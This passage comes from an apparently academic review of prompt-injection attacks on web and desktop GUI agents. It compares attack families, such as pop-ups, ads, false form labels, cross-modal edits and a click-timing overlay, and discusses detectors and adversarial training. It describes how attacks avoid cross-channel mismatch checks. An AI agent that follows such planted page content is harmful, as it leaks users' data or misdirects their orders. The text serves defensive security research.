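Success rates hardly support the division. The average rates for the four types lie within 4 percentage points of each other, while rates for individual models range from 0.5% to 42.3% on pop-ups alone. A model that resists one type also tends to resist the others. This pattern is strong, though the sample is small: across the eight models, the correlation between the success rates of any two types is about 0.9 or higher.

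Engagement rates support the division more strongly. Qwen3-VL followed 69.2% of the pop-ups, 15.0% of the advertisements and none of the links in ordinary content. An attack's placement and message together clearly affect whether some agents click. They have less effect on whether the attack succeeds, partly because the agents that clicked often abandoned the malicious task afterwards. Pop-ups had about one success for every three engagements, compared with roughly three for every five in ordinary content.

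After an initial phase that covered every type, the attacker chose which type to use, favouring whatever it expected to work. This weakens these comparisons, because the types didn't face the same mix of tasks and some may have had very few trials. GLM-4.6V-Flash is the only model that engaged most with ordinary content, and its two percentages there are exactly what 2 and 9 out of 13 trials would give.

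The sharper boundary in *ANGLER* is between the page and the user's request. The study also tested attacks that added malicious text to the request, and these succeeded 31.5% of the time on average. GPT-6.1 Sol resisted nearly all attacks on the page, but 32.5% of the request attacks succeeded against it. For Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 39.8% in the paper's detailed results but 32.9% in its discussion. The correlation between request attacks and pop-ups is only about 0.55. Newer models may have learned to distrust the page while still trusting text that appears to come from the user, so the relevant difference would be the text's source rather than its position on the page.

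*ANGLER*'s four types are a useful checklist of places to test, but they give little reason to think that each place exposes a separate weakness. The study doesn't include false form labels or altered pixels, so it can't show whether those attacks differ from planted instructions.

### Attacks that reach several channels

The 2024 pop-up attack is a simple mixed case, because its alternative text repeats the overlay's command in the accessibility tree. A defence that cleans only the screenshot or only the accessibility tree leaves the command in the other, and a check that compares the two finds no mismatch.

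An injected field that also carries a visible instruction belongs in a different category in the table. EIA's fake identity check appears in the screenshot and contains an instruction for the agent, so an attacker who wants the user's whole request has to leave more evidence than one who wants only a first name.

*SecureWebArena* (2025), a security benchmark, confines each attack to particular input channels and writes changes to the image and the text separately:

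$$\tilde{v}_t = v_t + \delta_v, \qquad \tilde{o}_t = (v_t,\ \mathcal{L}_t + \delta_l)$$

Here $v_t$ is the Set-of-Mark screenshot and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the page's text, while $\delta_v$ and $\delta_l$ are the attacker's additions to each. Treating the two additions separately makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. On a real page, however, one edit to the HTML often produces both.

*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025) combined image and text attacks and suggested adversarial training as a future defence. In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried adversarial training against attacks in which one edit puts the same false information into the screenshot and the accessibility tree. On MiniWob++, a set of small web tasks, attacks with a visual part were far more effective than text alone. The researchers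 take this as a sign that safety training has concentrated too much on text.

DMAST treats the agent and attacker as opponents in a zero-sum game. The agent first imitates a stronger model, then learns from examples whose reasoning stays on the task and doesn't acknowledge the injected content. Finally, the agent and attacker train against each other. On unfamiliar tasks, DMAST substantially reduced the attacks' success and doubled the efficiency of task completion. In-context defence takes nearly the opposite approach by having the agent list suspicious elements before it plans. Training an agent to stay on its task could help against several families, but it less obviously protects against a false field that the task seems to require.

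EIA's hidden field can be detected because its text appears in the accessibility tree but not in the screenshot. An attack that puts the same text in both channels leaves no such mismatch to flag. Training a model against attacks on one channel can also make it less robust to attacks on others, according to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems. The finding comes from models that combine several sensors, so it is only an analogy for web agents.

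*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) presents an attack that doesn't fit any of the four divisions. The agent takes a clean screenshot and decides to click "Place Order". Before the click arrives, malicious code activates a transparent layer over the page, and the order form goes to the attacker. Screenshots from before and after the change are pixel-identical.

This attack changes the page between the agent's screenshot and its click, so no channel was contaminated when the agent made its decision, and there was no content for it to obey or believe. The observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ are both unchanged, and only the effect of $a_t$ differs. A defence would have to check whether the page changed before the click. The attack is harder to carry out than planting a comment because the attacker must already be able to run code in the user's session.

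### The shared cause

One objection to treating the families as separate is that every attack on a page's content works because the agent lets untrusted content decide what it does. *PIPES* (2026) develops a version of this view. Its attacker controls one component of what the agent observes, such as a field in a web page or a tool's output, and replaces its value. The paper uses "state corruption" to mean making a component convey information outside its intended role. Different replacement values can serve the same goal, such as getting the agent to order from the attacker's shop.

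This account works well for a review that contains commands, because a review is supposed to describe a product. It works less well for EIA, in which a label for entering a first name is attached to the wrong field. Showing where to enter information is a label's normal role, so limiting each component to its proper role would remove the command in the review but not the false label.

A shared defence against the shared cause would have to stop pages from influencing what agents do, but agents need that influence to do their work. A user who asks for the best-reviewed kettle wants the reviews to decide which one the agent buys. Prismata can lock the account settings during that purchase, but it can't rule out influence over the choice of kettle. The objection is right about why agents are vulnerable, but it doesn't follow that one kind of evidence will expose every attack.

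### Weak classifiers

Failed transfer could also reflect poor detectors. The WAInjectBench classifier that recognised only WASP had very little training data, and WARD, which had far more, transferred much better.

The probes that Li and colleagues trained on the agent's internal state show that transfer results are hard to interpret in either direction. Transfer from text attacks to visible banners failed, but a probe trained on banners and accessibility-tree attacks reached an AUC of 0.752 on malicious text returned by a tool, close to the 0.771 of a probe trained on those attacks directly. The second result may not reflect transfer, because the probe may have responded only to the longer input. With only 20 test tasks, the true AUC could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.89.

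Whether or not a detector transfers between families, the result can't settle whether they are distinct unless the detector is strong and receives all the relevant evidence. A weak classifier is a less likely explanation for the EIA result, because PromptArmor uses the same capable model on both kinds of text. Even a better classifier would lack the evidence that the label is false if it received only the label.

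### Variation within a family

The strongest objection to treating the families as distinct is that differences within a family can also be larger than differences between families. PromptArmor caught 92% of EIA's explicit instructions and 96% of VPI-Bench's web-page texts, a gap of 4 points between two families. Within EIA, its detection rates for texts with and without an instruction differed by 92 points. WARD stopped every explicit pop-up in VPI-Bench and almost none of the ordinary-looking ones. Rewriting the WASP texts without explicit instructions roughly halved PromptArmor's detection rate.

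In each of these cases, the variation within the family corresponds to a difference in evidence. The objection therefore undermines only the last of the argument's four steps. A developer would learn more from separate results for open commands, false claims, mismatched fields and altered pixels than from separate ones for posts, pop-ups and advertisements.

A better experiment would vary place and content independently. It could put the same command and the same false sign-in notice in a post, a pop-up and an advertisement, and use the same agent and defence each time. If the results depended on the content, the place would matter mainly because it determines who can mount the attack. *ANGLER* comes close to this design, but its messages differ from place to place. Zhang and colleagues compared open commands with ordinary notices, but only in pop-ups.
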